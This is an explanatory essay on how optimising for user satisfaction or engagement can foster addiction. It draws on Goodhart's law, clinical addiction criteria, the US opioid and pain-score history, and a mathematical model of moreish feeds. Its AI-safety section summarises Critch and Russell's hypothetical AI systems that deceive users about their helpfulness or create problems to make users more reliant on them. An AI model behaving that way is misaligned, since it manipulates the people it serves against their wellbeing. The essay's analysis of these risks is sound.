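# How optimising for user satisfaction or engagement can produce addiction

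## Proxies for wellbeing and the meaning of addiction

Optimising for user satisfaction or engagement means repeatedly adjusting a service so that people rate it more highly or use it more. Hospitals can do this using patient surveys, social media companies using minutes spent on the app, and chatbot makers using thumbs-up buttons. None of them can directly measure whether the people they serve are better off, because wellbeing (how well a person's life goes for them over time) becomes apparent slowly and is hard to record. They therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for wellbeing.

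The worry about proxies is that a good score becomes weaker evidence of benefit the harder a system optimises for it. A system can harm people by succeeding at a measure that stands in for their good, and addiction is one form the harm can take. The system may be software that learns or an organisation with targets and bonuses. Nobody has to intend the harm or even make a mistake in the ordinary sense, since the software can run exactly as its designers specified and the staff can hit every target. The worry is easy to overstate, and it doesn't imply that popular products are harmful or that somebody is tricking every person who spends hours on one. Most heavy use of most things is probably fine.

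### Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing

Engagement is observed use, such as clicks, session length, messages sent and return visits. A satisfaction rating is what users say about an experience when asked. Either can rise without wellbeing improving, and one can rise without the other.

Take a woman who watches short videos in bed. In January she watches for forty minutes a night, gives the app four stars when a prompt comes up, and sleeps seven and a half hours. By April she watches for two hours. She still gives four stars, because the clips are still funny, but she now sleeps under six hours and has begun to make errors at work. Her engagement has tripled, her rating hasn't moved and her wellbeing has fallen. The company has the first two numbers, and neither gives it any cause for alarm. (It can go the other way too. A four-minute video that teaches her to fix a dripping tap produces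 very little engagement and a fair amount of good.)

A rating contains a judgement, which a click may not, but only about a moment. It leaves out consequences that haven't happened yet or that the user blames on something else.

Substituting one of these for another is routine. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives the example of a platform that wants to know what people like and so measures what they click on. It also cites a 2012 blog post in which Google treated longer viewing on YouTube as a sign of happier viewers. The inference has some basis, since people do mostly go back to what they like, and a video service whose viewers leave after ten seconds has probably got something wrong. Problems start when the company turns the sign into a goal.

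### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in a 1997 article. As Thomas and Uminsky recount, central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases, the relationship then broke down.

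There is more than one way for it to break. A 2019 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which Thomas and Uminsky summarise, has four:

- Regressional: the proxy is only partly the goal, so choosing the highest scorers also selects for the part that isn't.
- Extremal: the relationship holds over the ordinary range and fails far outside it. Forty minutes of video may track enjoyment when five hours doesn't.
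- Causal: the proxy goes along with the goal without producing it. Happy customers come back, but bringing customers back with a stream of notifications doesn't make them happy.
- Adversarial: somebody games the number. When England's health service set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, official figures had 90% of patients seen within four hours. Only 69% of patients said the same in a survey. Some hospitals had kept people queuing in ambulances.

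Machine learning is unusually exposed to this problem because training adjusts a model to improve a chosen measure, so the measure is a target from the start.

Still, Goodhart's law alone doesn't explain addiction. The central banks' indicators stopped being informative, which is a failure of measurement. Engagement and ratings are also unusual in that they come from a person's behaviour, and the service can change that person.

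### The idea in AI safety

Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, considered this possibility some time ago. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort society-wide harms from AI into six types, based on who is accountable and whether they intended the harm. Harm can come from a technology with no single responsible maker, from one with a bigger impact than its makers expected, from one that turns out worse than expected, from makers who are indifferent to harm they can foresee, from criminals, and from states.

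Critch and Russell illustrate the third type, "worse than expected", with two invented stories, about an email helper and a diplomatic mediator that learn to make people need them. They conclude from these that "using a technology frequently is not the same as benefiting from it". They also say that a system whose objective depends entirely on user feedback might learn to deceive users into thinking it more helpful than it is. A system whose objective rises with engagement might learn what they call racketeering, creating new problems for users that leave them more reliant on it.

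In another of their stories, users of an advice chatbot report large benefits in a six-month trial and almost never regret using it. After its release, more than half of people in their twenties start using it regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and whole groups of friends who hear the same advice leave their jobs or colleges together. Users in the trial may have rated their satisfaction honestly, but the trial could not detect this effect because it had not recruited whole groups of friends.

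These stories show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates. The taxonomy is more useful for distinguishing levels of intent. A company that doesn't know what its system has learned belongs under "worse than expected". If it finds out, profits and changes nothing, it moves to "willful indifference", even though the software is the same.

### What clinicians mean by addiction

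In everyday speech a biscuit can be addictive. Clinicians work from two manuals with stricter tests. One is the DSM-5, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013. It has eleven criteria for a substance use disorder, which *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders* sorts into four groups:

- Loss of control: the person uses more, or for longer, than they meant to, and cannot cut down or stop.
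- Physical symptoms: tolerance, withdrawal and craving.
- Forsaking other activities: the person spends a great deal of time getting, using or recovering from the substance, and gives up important parts of life for it.
- Problems from use: the person fails at duties at work, school or home, carries on despite trouble with other people, carries on despite a physical or psychological problem, or uses the substance where doing so is dangerous.

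Tolerance means that a person needs more of a substance to get the same effect. Withdrawal is the set of symptoms that appear when someone cuts down, and taking more of the substance relieves them. That gives the person a reason to continue even if the substance no longer does them any good.

According to *Genetics of substance use disorders*, a person who meets two criteria within twelve months can be diagnosed with a substance use disorder. Two or three criteria make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe. People often use the word "addiction" only for severe cases. A usage log could show the time spent, but most of the other criteria depend on what the person intended, tried to do or lost, which a log doesn't record.

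The other manual is the eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* list three features of gaming disorder: impaired control over gaming, giving gaming increasing priority until it comes before other interests and daily activities, and continuing or escalating despite bad consequences. The pattern must significantly impair the person's life and would normally have been evident for at least a year. WHO adds that only a small proportion of players seem to have the disorder. Gambling disorder has the same three features, according to *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11*. Also according to the paper, clinicians can diagnose either disorder as mainly online or mainly offline, and can do so before a year has passed if symptoms are severe.

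In *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, the psychiatrist Naomi Fineberg treats those three features as the core of addiction to both substances and behaviours. In short, they are impaired control over use that continues despite harm.

Tolerance and withdrawal are not among the three, but they are among the nine criteria that the DSM-5 proposes for "internet gaming disorder", which *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* lists. The proposed diagnosis requires any five of the nine, so two people could both qualify with only one symptom in common. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* reports this objection and another, that some criteria distinguish poorly between addicted and non-addicted players. For example, players with and without the disorder report gaming to escape a bad mood.

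### Heavy use, habit and dependence

Heavy use refers only to the amount of use. A retired man who plays online chess for five hours a day, enjoys it and stops when his grandchildren arrive is a heavy user, but he isn't addicted. A habit is an action that a cue triggers without much thought, such as reaching for a phone in a lift, and many habits are good for people.

Dependence is a state in which stopping is distressing or disruptive because of past use, and it can exist without addiction. *Food Addiction in the Light of DSM-5* points out that the DSM-5 describes a withdrawal syndrome for caffeine but has no caffeine use disorder, so someone who gets a headache on a morning without coffee is dependent but has no disorder. It also notes that the manual has no withdrawal syndrome for hallucinogens, so a person can have a use disorder without withdrawal. Dependence doesn't have to be chemical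 either. A driver who has used satellite navigation for ten years and can no longer cross her own city without it is dependent on it, and she may be quite happy with that.

Diagnostic manuals add to the confusion because they differ on the word "dependence". The DSM used it as the name of a diagnosis until the DSM-5 dropped it in 2013. *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* says this change sharpened the difference between the old diagnosis and physiological dependence. ICD-11 keeps the name. In *Alcohol, Drugs and Addictive Behaviors in ICD-11*, Saunders (2025) describes four substance diagnoses that range from hazardous use, through a single harmful episode and a harmful pattern, to "substance dependence". For apps and chatbots, the wider sense of "dependence" is more useful because many of the effects of stopping, such as losing a skill, a routine or a source of company, aren't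 bodily symptoms.

### Which online behaviours have a diagnosis

Saunders counts only gambling disorder and gaming disorder as specific behavioural addictions in ICD-11. Compulsive sexual behaviour is also a diagnosis, but Billieux, Fineberg and colleagues (2024), in *Disorders Due to Addictive Behaviors and Impulse Control Disorders*, place it with kleptomania and pyromania among the impulse control disorders. *The Problematic Behaviour Scale (PBS-5)* suggests that a residual ICD-11 category might cover other problematic behaviours, and Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests the same for social media use. The DSM-5-TR, the current American manual, is stricter than ICD-11.

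| Online behaviour | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Gambling disorder | Gambling disorder, the only behavioural addiction in the manual |
| Gaming | Gaming disorder | Internet gaming disorder, for research only |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour, including pornography use | A diagnosis, but as an impulse control disorder | No addiction diagnosis |
| Social media, shopping, compulsive health searches | None of their own; possibly "other specified disorder due to addictive behaviours" | No addiction diagnosis |

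Neither manual has an addiction diagnosis specific to chatbot use, but that doesn't show that chatbot use is harmless. The WHO adds a category when there is sufficient evidence that the condition exists and the category is useful, so a new behaviour will lack one for years even if it is harmful.

Researchers use the umbrella term "problematic usage of the internet". In November 2026, a Lancet Psychiatry commission of thirty experts led by Fineberg estimated that it may affect 10% or more of the world's population. Jang (2026), in *The Lancet Psychiatry Urges Rules for Infinite Scroll, Autoplay and Addictive Design*, reports that the commission's definition requires both harm and difficulty with self-control, so time online alone doesn't qualify. However, the definition covers everything from minor everyday difficulties to serious disorders, and many of the behaviours fall short of a clinical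 diagnosis, according to Krone's *Expertenkommission warnt vor digitalen Suchtfallen*. The 10% estimate therefore can't be read as a rate of addiction.

### From proxy to addiction in five steps

The full process has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Someone chooses a proxy. The evidence is documentary: a statement, like Google's in 2012, that the company takes the number as a sign of users' good. If a company only ever wanted advertising revenue, the harm may be just as great, but the cause is then a conflict of interest, and a better measure of wellbeing wouldn't fix it unless something made the company care about it.

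2. A system earns rewards for raising the proxy. The reward might be a term in a training objective, a weight in a ranking formula or a manager's bonus. Showing this takes the formula or the contract, and it takes the weights, because a ranking in which watch time counts for a twentieth of the score is under little pressure from watch time.

3. The system finds what raises the proxy. Software does this by trying variations and keeping those that score well, and organisations do something similar more slowly. The best evidence would compare two versions that differ only in what they are rewarded for. It also has to show that the winning behaviour is something other than being useful, since a service that simply gets better will usually raise its engagement as well.

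4. Use changes the user. She builds up tolerance, or craves the next session, or loses a skill or a circle of friends. This is probably the hardest step to establish. A finding that heavy users are unhappier won't do, because unhappy people may turn to their phones more. Krone reports that the Lancet Psychiatry commission found problematic use often occurring alongside depression, anxiety and poor sleep, with cause and effect mostly unclear. Good evidence would assign people to more or less use at random, or follow the same people for months, and it would measure control and craving as well as minutes.

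5. The changed user raises the proxy further. The woman with the videos now supplies two hours of viewing a night where she used to supply forty minutes, and a system that learns from viewing time will serve more of whatever kept her up. This doesn't have to happen. Users who feel worse may delete the app, in which case the proxy falls and the pressure runs against the harm. Telling the two apart takes a pair of records for the same people over the same months, one of how much control they have over their use and one of what the system showed them.

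## Pain scores and opioid prescribing in the United States

The best-known satisfaction measure that critics blame for addiction comes from American hospitals. In the late 1990s hospitals began routinely asking patients how much pain they were in, and from 2012 the federal government paid hospitals partly according to what patients said about their pain care. Over the same years, deaths rose from opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine, oxycodone and heroin. Opioids relieve short-term pain very well, but they cause tolerance, can lead to addiction, and in overdose can kill by slowing breathing.

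The evidence only partly supports critics who say that hospitals wanted good pain scores, that opioids raised those scores, and that patients became addicted as a result. Prescribing had already peaked by the time hospitals' income depended on the scores, and several studies suggest that extra opioids didn't improve the scores.

### How pain became a target

Badly treated pain was a real problem and still is. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* (Hyland, Brockhaus et al., 2021) reports that fewer than half of American surgical patients say they got adequate relief, and that 75–88% describe their pain after surgery as moderate, severe or extreme.

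James Campbell, president of the American Pain Society, a professional body, wanted nurses to treat pain as a fifth vital sign, alongside the temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure that they check and record for every patient at set times. He argued that if staff assessed pain with the same zeal, patients would have a much better chance of proper treatment (quoted in ACP Hospitalist, 2014). Campbell used the label to get pain noticed, and conceded to NPR (2019) that pain isn't strictly a vital sign, since it doesn't show whether the body's vital functions are working.

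Campbell gave the speech on 12 November 1995, according to the heading of *APS 1995 Presidential Address*, which the society printed in its newsletter. Later accounts often date the campaign to 1996, as The Guardian's *Enduring pain* (2018) does.

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, took up the idea next. Sources disagree about when, mostly because they are dating different things. The VHA launched a national pain strategy with routine screening in 1998, according to *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis*. Its "fifth vital sign" initiative drew national attention in 1999, and it published a toolkit for staff in 2000. (The directive that the veterans paper cites for the 1998 launch has a 2009 number, so it can't settle the matter.)

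The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, released pain standards in 2000 and began applying them in 2001, which is why both years appear in the literature. The standards required hospitals to assess and document patients' pain. Sources disagree about whether the commission also declared pain a vital sign. *Recent advances in acute pain management* states that it did so in 2001. One of the commission's executives denies this in *Dismantling the opioid crisis* (2019), a letter to a medical journal, and attributes the declaration to the American Pain Society.

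The commission helped to spread the slogan, but it didn't invent it or require anyone to adopt it. According to the American College of Surgeons (2019), the commission printed the veterans' initiative alongside its 2001 standards as an example of good implementation, then removed it in 2002 when people raised concerns. Skeptical Scalpel's *The opioid epidemic* (2017), a critical blog post, cites a December 2001 monograph from the commission that uses the phrase five times.

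### How pain scores came to affect hospital income

Until then, a hospital that recorded pain poorly risked trouble with an inspector. A survey called the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS) gave hospitals a financial stake as well. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public insurance for older Americans, has published hospitals' results since 2008. Three of the questions concerned pain. One asked whether the patient had needed medicine for it. The other two asked how often staff had controlled the pain well and how often they had done everything they could to help, and only the answer "always" counted in a hospital's favour.

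CMS then tied the survey to payment through Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, which withholds part of each hospital's Medicare income and redistributes it according to performance. *Association of the Medicare Value-Based Purchasing Program With Changes in Patient Care* dates the link to 2011, and other accounts say 2013. Both dates are defensible because survey answers started to count in July 2011 and payments started to change in October 2012, when federal fiscal year 2013 began.

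The scheme gave hospitals only a very weak financial incentive to improve their pain scores. RevCycleIntelligence's *How Beneficiary Preferences Can Impact Hospital VBP Payment Incentives* reports that it withholds 2% of a hospital's Medicare payments. In fiscal 2017, the last year in which pain counted, patient experience made up a quarter of the total score, and pain accounted for up to 10 of the 100 points for patient experience. Pain scores therefore determined about 0.05% of a hospital's Medicare payments, or $50,000 for a hospital that received $100 million. The gap between the best and worst performers could be a few times larger, because high scorers earn back more than was withheld. If the scores changed what doctors did, it was probably because managers put stronger pressure on them through bonuses, league tables or informal conversations.

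### Why CMS removed the questions

By 2016 many doctors were convinced that the survey was doing harm. RealClearHealth's *Do Incentives Nudge Docs to Prescribe Opioids for Pain?* (2016) summarises their argument that asking patients whether staff did "everything they could" sets unrealistic expectations, which doctors who fear a financial penalty will meet with opioids. In KevinMD (2016), a physician who had campaigned against the questions for four years described how hard it was to refuse a patient more medication while thinking about satisfaction scores. In April 2016 Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing asked the Joint Commission to re-examine its standards. The commission replied five days later that critics had misunderstood the standards, according to the American Hospital Association (2016).

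The American Hospital Association took a milder position in *AHA urges CMS to suspend pain-related questions in Hospital VBP Program*. It wanted CMS to keep asking patients about pain and publishing the answers, but to stop using them to set hospital payments until the questions had been redesigned.

CMS announced in July 2016 that it would remove pain scores from the payment formula, and finalised the rule that November. The change applied from fiscal 2018, which began in October 2017. CMS said it knew of no study linking the pain scores to opioid prescribing and was acting out of caution. In January 2018 it replaced the old questions with new ones about whether staff had talked to patients about their pain. It dropped the new questions too, for patients discharged from October 2019 onwards, after Congress passed a law on the opioid crisis.

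The Joint Commission rewrote its standards too, in its *R3 Report* (2017), and hospitals had to comply by January 2018. Under the new standards, a numerical pain scale is not enough on its own, and staff must also look at how pain affects what the patient can do.

### What a pain score leaves out

Suppose a man goes home two days after knee surgery with sixty oxycodone tablets. A fortnight later, he fills in a survey about his hospital stay. His knee hurts less than he feared and the nurses were kind, so he ticks "always" for how often his pain was well controlled, and his answer counts towards the hospital's score. Months later he is still taking oxycodone because he feels ill and can't sleep when he stops, but no one at the hospital ever asks him about this.

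Patients receive HCAHPS surveys between 48 hours and six weeks after discharge (ECRI, 2017), when many still have opioids at home. Researchers usually define persistent opioid use after surgery as use that continues beyond 90 days. The survey therefore closes before a patient's use could count as persistent.

*The rising tide of opioid use and abuse* (Koepke, Manning and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of more than 36,000 people who had not been taking opioids before elective surgery, about 6% of whom became chronic users. The rate was similar for major and minor operations, which suggests that the severity of the surgery doesn't explain it. Hyland and colleagues give a range of 6–10% for such patients and add that one in four chronic users may develop an opioid use disorder. Together, these figures would mean 15 to 25 cases of the disorder per 1,000 patients. This estimate is crude,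 because some people keep taking opioids for continuing pain, and poorly controlled pain after surgery is itself a risk factor for lasting pain.

Longer prescriptions also carry a higher risk of long-term use. Koepke and colleagues report an analysis of a million insured patients in which this risk rose with every extra day of treatment from the third day on. About 15% of those whose first course lasted more than eight days became long-term users, as did about 30% of those whose first course lasted 31 days or more. Doctors presumably gave longer courses to people in worse pain, so the drugs don't explain all of this rise. But there is good reason to think they explain some of it, because people develop tolerance to opioids, which can also make them more sensitive to pain.

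The score also leaves out harm to anyone other than the patient. Between 42% and 71% of opioid pills go unused after surgery, according to Hyland and colleagues, and two-thirds of the prescription opioids that people take for non-medical reasons come from a friend or relative. If a patient's nephew takes the leftover pills, the harm might be recorded in an addiction clinic's files or on a death certificate, but it won't affect the hospital's rating.

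### Evidence that the scores raised prescribing

Most of the evidence comes from doctors' own accounts. BenefitsPRO (2016) cites a 2014 survey of 150 doctors, about half of whom felt that performance ratings put pressure on them to prescribe painkillers. *The Association of Patient Satisfaction-Based Incentives with Primary Care Physician Opioid Prescribing*, by Carrico, Mahoney and colleagues, is more useful because it compares family doctors in Colorado who had a financial stake in satisfaction surveys with those who did not. Among doctors whose practices used the surveys, 36% of those with an incentive reported at least a slight impact on their opioid prescribing, compared with 12% of those without one. However, only 146 of the 1,404 doctors emailed replied, and those with a grievance about satisfaction surveys were probably more likely to respond.

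*Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* (Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 doctors and nurses at six hospitals in one Midwestern system. One nurse described a patient with a stomach disorder who kept returning to the emergency room instead of seeing a regular doctor. The nurse said that staff kept giving in and supplying pain medicine for the sake of satisfaction scores. This account comes close to showing, in one patient, how pursuing those scores can lead to dependence.

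Other clinicians in the same interviews blamed factors unrelated to satisfaction, such as pre-filled order sheets for surgical patients and pressure to free beds quickly in emergency departments. One doctor said that colleagues would prescribe a 30-day supply because a patient who returned within 30 days counted against them as a readmission. Readmission counts are also a proxy, and removing the pain questions from HCAHPS would not change their effect on prescribing. Most of the interviews also took place after CMS had stopped paying for pain scores, so either the pressure continued after the payments ended or clinicians had got used to blaming the payments.

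Critics often cite *The Cost of Satisfaction*, a 2012 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues that followed about 52,000 American adults in a national survey. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more on prescription drugs than the least satisfied quarter and were 26% more likely to die during the follow-up. This shows that satisfied patients aren't necessarily healthier, but the survey asked people about their regular doctors, not about hospital pain care, and the study didn't single out opioids. The researchers adjusted for health, but very ill people may see their doctors more often and come to like them, in which case the illness explains both the satisfaction and the deaths.

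The closest thing to an experiment is a 2021 paper by Liu, Gauri and Jindal, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021). They matched similar hospitals and used difference-in-differences to compare how their scores changed under the payment scheme. Pain management was the only measure that improved. Heartland Daily News' *Opioids Bought Better Ratings for Hospitals* attributes the improvement to opioid prescribing. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the abstract reports scores, not the number of pills, and hospitals could also have raised their scores by answering call bells faster or making better use of nerve blocks. Liu and colleagues worried that removing pain from the formula would weaken the scheme. The scheme may not have raised patients' ratings much at all. In a study of 2008 to 2014 summarised by the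 American Hospital Association, patient experience improved more slowly after the scheme began than before.

Giving a child an opioid may improve parents' ratings of care. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* (Donaldson, Heyming and colleagues, 2021) examined 15,895 visits to one children's emergency department. When staff gave the child an opioid, 71.6% of parents said that staff had definitely done everything they could about the child's discomfort, compared with 65.5% of other parents. Opioids were also associated with higher overall ratings of the department, even after the researchers controlled for diagnosis, pain and urgency, while other painkillers were not.

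The one exception was that parents of 17-year-olds who got an opioid for mild pain were the least satisfied. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that these parents saw the drug as a needless risk, which seems plausible because the visits took place in 2018 and 2019, when the opioid crisis was widely known. A hospital that cared only about ratings would have done best to withhold opioids from these teenagers, which happened to be in the patients' interests too. Only 28.9% of the parents who started the survey finished it, though, and staff gave opioids in just 786 of the visits.

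### Evidence that opioids did not raise the scores

If opioids make patients more satisfied, hospitals that prescribe more should get higher satisfaction scores. Researchers in Michigan tested this in a study published in 2017, using insurance claims for more than 31,000 surgical patients. They sorted the data into five groups by the quantity of opioids prescribed after surgery. The average pain-management score was nearly the same in the lowest group (69.5) and the highest (69.1), according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*. However, the range of prescribing was fairly narrow. The lowest group had less than the equivalent of 356 milligrams of morphine and the highest more than 465, so the cut-offs are only about 30% apart. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a hospital halved its prescriptions.

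*Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) studied keyhole hip surgery patients at a New York hospital that introduced an opioid-prescribing policy in October 2018. It compared 88 patients who had surgery before the policy with 25 who had it afterwards. The average prescription fell by 56.5%, from about 33 tablets of oxycodone to about 15. Satisfaction with pain control barely changed, from 4.78 out of 5 to 4.76.

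This is encouraging, but the study is small, and the scores were so close to the maximum that they could show little except a large drop. The researchers calculated that the sample was large enough to detect a change of about a third of a point. A smaller drop would have gone undetected, and it might still cost money under a payment formula that counts only the best possible answer. The patients also weren't randomly assigned, and attitudes to opioids were changing quickly in those years. By 2018 patients may have expected fewer pills and been happier with fewer.

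The veterans' hospitals, which had taken up the fifth vital sign in the late 1990s, also cut back on opioids. According to *Changes in postoperative opioid prescribing across three diverse healthcare systems, 2010–2020*, they rapidly reduced the doses they sent home with surgical patients, and patients' pain scores stayed the same. The share of patients still getting opioids long after surgery also fell. Much else changed over the decade, so these trends aren't proof, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that patients needed the earlier doses to keep pain down.

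These studies don't rule out that the scores raised prescribing, because an incentive works through what doctors believe will raise the score, and they can be wrong. Bloom and colleagues cite a survey of emergency physicians in which half thought opioids made patients more satisfied and about 30% thought they improved survey scores. A doctor who believes this will prescribe more opioids even if doing so doesn't help the hospital. The result would be more opioids with no better scores, which fits both the testimony and the Michigan data. That would be worse than the outcome critics describe, because patients would bear the risk and nobody would benefit.

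Measuring pain isn't necessarily harmful. *Cancer pain assessment and management* (Diernberger, Clausen and colleagues, 2023) used data from a trial that randomly assigned 19 British cancer centres to usual care or a structured bedside assessment. Staff using the assessment asked what kind of pain the patient had as well as how bad it was, and used the answers to choose specific treatments. Their patients got better relief, and spending on opioids was £17.90 per patient, against £25.80 under usual care. The cost comparison was an afterthought to the main trial, and cost is only a rough guide to dose. Even so, these centres paid close attention to pain, apparently without using more opioids. Their staff could use the assessment to decide what to do next, and no one was paying them for a high score.

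### Purdue, heroin and fentanyl

The main rival explanation is marketing. In 1996, within months of Campbell's speech, the drug company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone pill, and promoted it as less prone to abuse than other opioids. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to federal charges of misleading doctors about this. Koepke and colleagues describe how drug companies also used the fifth-vital-sign slogan in their promotion and paid for educational material on pain, some of which the Joint Commission distributed. Because the campaign and the marketing reached the same doctors at the same time with much the same message, their effects are very difficult to separate.

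Abby Alpert and colleagues partly separated them in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022). When OxyContin came out, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe drugs of its class on triplicate forms, with a copy for the state. Purdue's research had suggested that doctors in those states would be reluctant to prescribe the drug, and the company marketed it less there. OxyContin use was about half as high in those states as elsewhere. Overdose deaths had followed similar trends in both groups of states before 1996. Afterwards they rose much faster in the states without the forms, and the gap persisted for two decades, long after the triplicate programmes had ended. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had over a third fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had started with triplicate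 rules.

The Joint Commission's standards and HCAHPS applied in all fifty states, so hospitals in triplicate states had to record pain just as hospitals elsewhere did. If measuring pain had been enough to cause the crisis, the triplicate states should have been hit just as badly. This argument isn't conclusive, because a doctor who dislikes filling in forms will resist pressure from pain scores as well as from sales representatives. But it suggests that pain scores were more likely a contributing factor than the main cause.

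Doctors were also misinformed about the risk of addiction. A short letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who were given narcotics and had no history of addiction. People later cited it as evidence that opioids were safe in general, although supervised hospital patients are a poor guide to people who take the pills at home for months. A doctor who believed that addiction was rare didn't need pressure from scores to prescribe opioids, because she would have seen them as a cheap and safe treatment for a patient who rated their pain eight out of ten.

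Most of the later overdose deaths involved drugs other than prescription opioids. After Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush and inject in 2010, heroin use began to rise, and heroin deaths tripled by 2014, according to *A Biopsychosocial Overview of the Opioid Crisis*. Fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid that dealers mix into heroin and counterfeit pills, was then involved in more deaths than either heroin or prescription opioids. By 2017, prescription opioids were involved in only 24.2% of fatal overdoses, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures quoted by the American College of Surgeons. The CDC's provisional count for 2024 was about 80,000 overdose deaths, down from about 110,000 in 2023. About 55,000 of the 2024 deaths involved opioids, and nearly nine in ten of those involved synthetic opioids, mainly illegal fentanyl.

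These deaths are partly linked to prescribing. More than 80% of heroin users in modern samples had misused prescription opioids first, according to Hyland and colleagues. But most people who misuse prescription opioids never move on to heroin, and many of those now dying from fentanyl began using drugs well after hospitals had cut back on prescribing.

### How much the pain score can explain

Linking payment to pain scores can't have caused the rise in opioid prescribing, because CMS first paid for the scores in 2012, the year prescribing peaked. According to the CDC, American pharmacies dispensed about 81 opioid prescriptions per 100 people that year and about 59 in 2017, when CMS stopped paying for the scores. The Colorado survey gives some reason to think the rate might have fallen faster without the incentive, but any such effect was probably small given the sums involved.

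The earlier campaign, from 1995 to 2001, is a more plausible cause of the rise in opioid prescribing. Its timing fits, it reached almost every hospital, and it turned a patient's pain into a number that staff had to record and felt they had to lower. It also gave Purdue a respectable slogan. Prescribing would probably have grown more slowly without it, but no study has isolated its effect, so any specific percentage would be a guess. Evidence from the triplicate states suggests that the campaign would have done much less damage without a heavily marketed drug. The pain score was probably a secondary cause of the prescription phase of the crisis and a remote cause of the fentanyl deaths that followed.

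## When more use stops meaning more benefit

Doctors who prescribed opioids to please patients were guessing at what would raise their satisfaction scores, and some probably guessed wrong. A company that runs a video feed can instead show half its users one version and half another, see which group stays longer, and keep that group's version. After a few hundred tests like this, people will use the feed more, but whether they are better off depends on why they stayed.

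Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who refills the bowl assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Companies make the same assumption about clicks and viewing time. The assumption is often harmless, as when a host refills an empty salad bowl.

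### Two selves and one feed

The user in the model has two selves. Her considered self thinks ahead, decides whether to open the app and knows when she has seen enough. Her impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. (Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 2 and system 1.) Four numbers describe what happens when she uses the feed:

- v is the average value of an item to her considered self while she is still interested.
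- W is what she could gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested in more.
- p is the feed's moreishness, the probability that an item draws her on to the next one before she has considered whether to stop.

A session has two parts. In the first, the user is interested, and each item leaves her better off by v − W on average. This part lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, where q is the chance after each item that she is still interested. If q is 0.8, the average is five items.

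Once she has had enough, she would like to leave, but her impulsive self may not let her. With probability p, the last item draws her on to another, which gives her nothing and costs her W. That item may draw her on in turn. On average she watches p/(1−p) of these unwanted items, which comes to one if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. Adding the two parts together gives:

Average session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

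Average net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Before opening the app, a user can reflect and estimate the net benefit of using it. If her estimate is negative, she doesn't open the app, and the session length is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues count only the considered self's gains as benefit, which is debatable. A tired nurse who meant to read a novel but watched silly clips instead may have had a better evening. If impulsive enjoyment has some value in itself, her loss from the extra items is smaller than W, and the model overstates it.

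### A worked example

Let W be 1, v be 1.5 and q be 0.8. If the feed has no moreishness, the user watches five items on average and gains 0.5 from each, so her net benefit is 2.5.

Now the company tests new versions, and the ones that win happen to be more moreish. When p reaches 0.5, the average session is six items long and her benefit has fallen to 1.5. When p reaches 5/7, the average session is 7.5 items long and her benefit is zero, because the harm from the 2.5 unwanted items cancels out the gain from the first five. The company sees her sessions get steadily longer until p passes 5/7, when she goes "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, and stops using the app. They prove that if only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

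The company could also have lengthened its sessions by finding clips that hold her interest longer. That would raise q and leave p at zero. The table compares the two methods.

| Average session length | Net benefit if the feed became more moreish | Net benefit if her interest lasted longer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 items | 1.5 | 3 |
| 7.5 items | 0 | 3.75 |

The company can observe only session length, so it can't tell which of the two benefit columns applies. Recording every session instead of the average doesn't solve this, because swapping the values of p and q doesn't change the mix of short and long sessions. A feed with q at 0.8 and p at 0.5 produces the same mix as one with q at 0.5 and p at 0.8. If v is 4, the user gains 14 per session from one feed and 2 from the other.

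The number of people who visit is more informative. Some users have better things to do, so they have a higher W. As a feed becomes more moreish, they leave first, while those who remain stay longer. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign, and a company that looks only at its current users' sessions will miss it.

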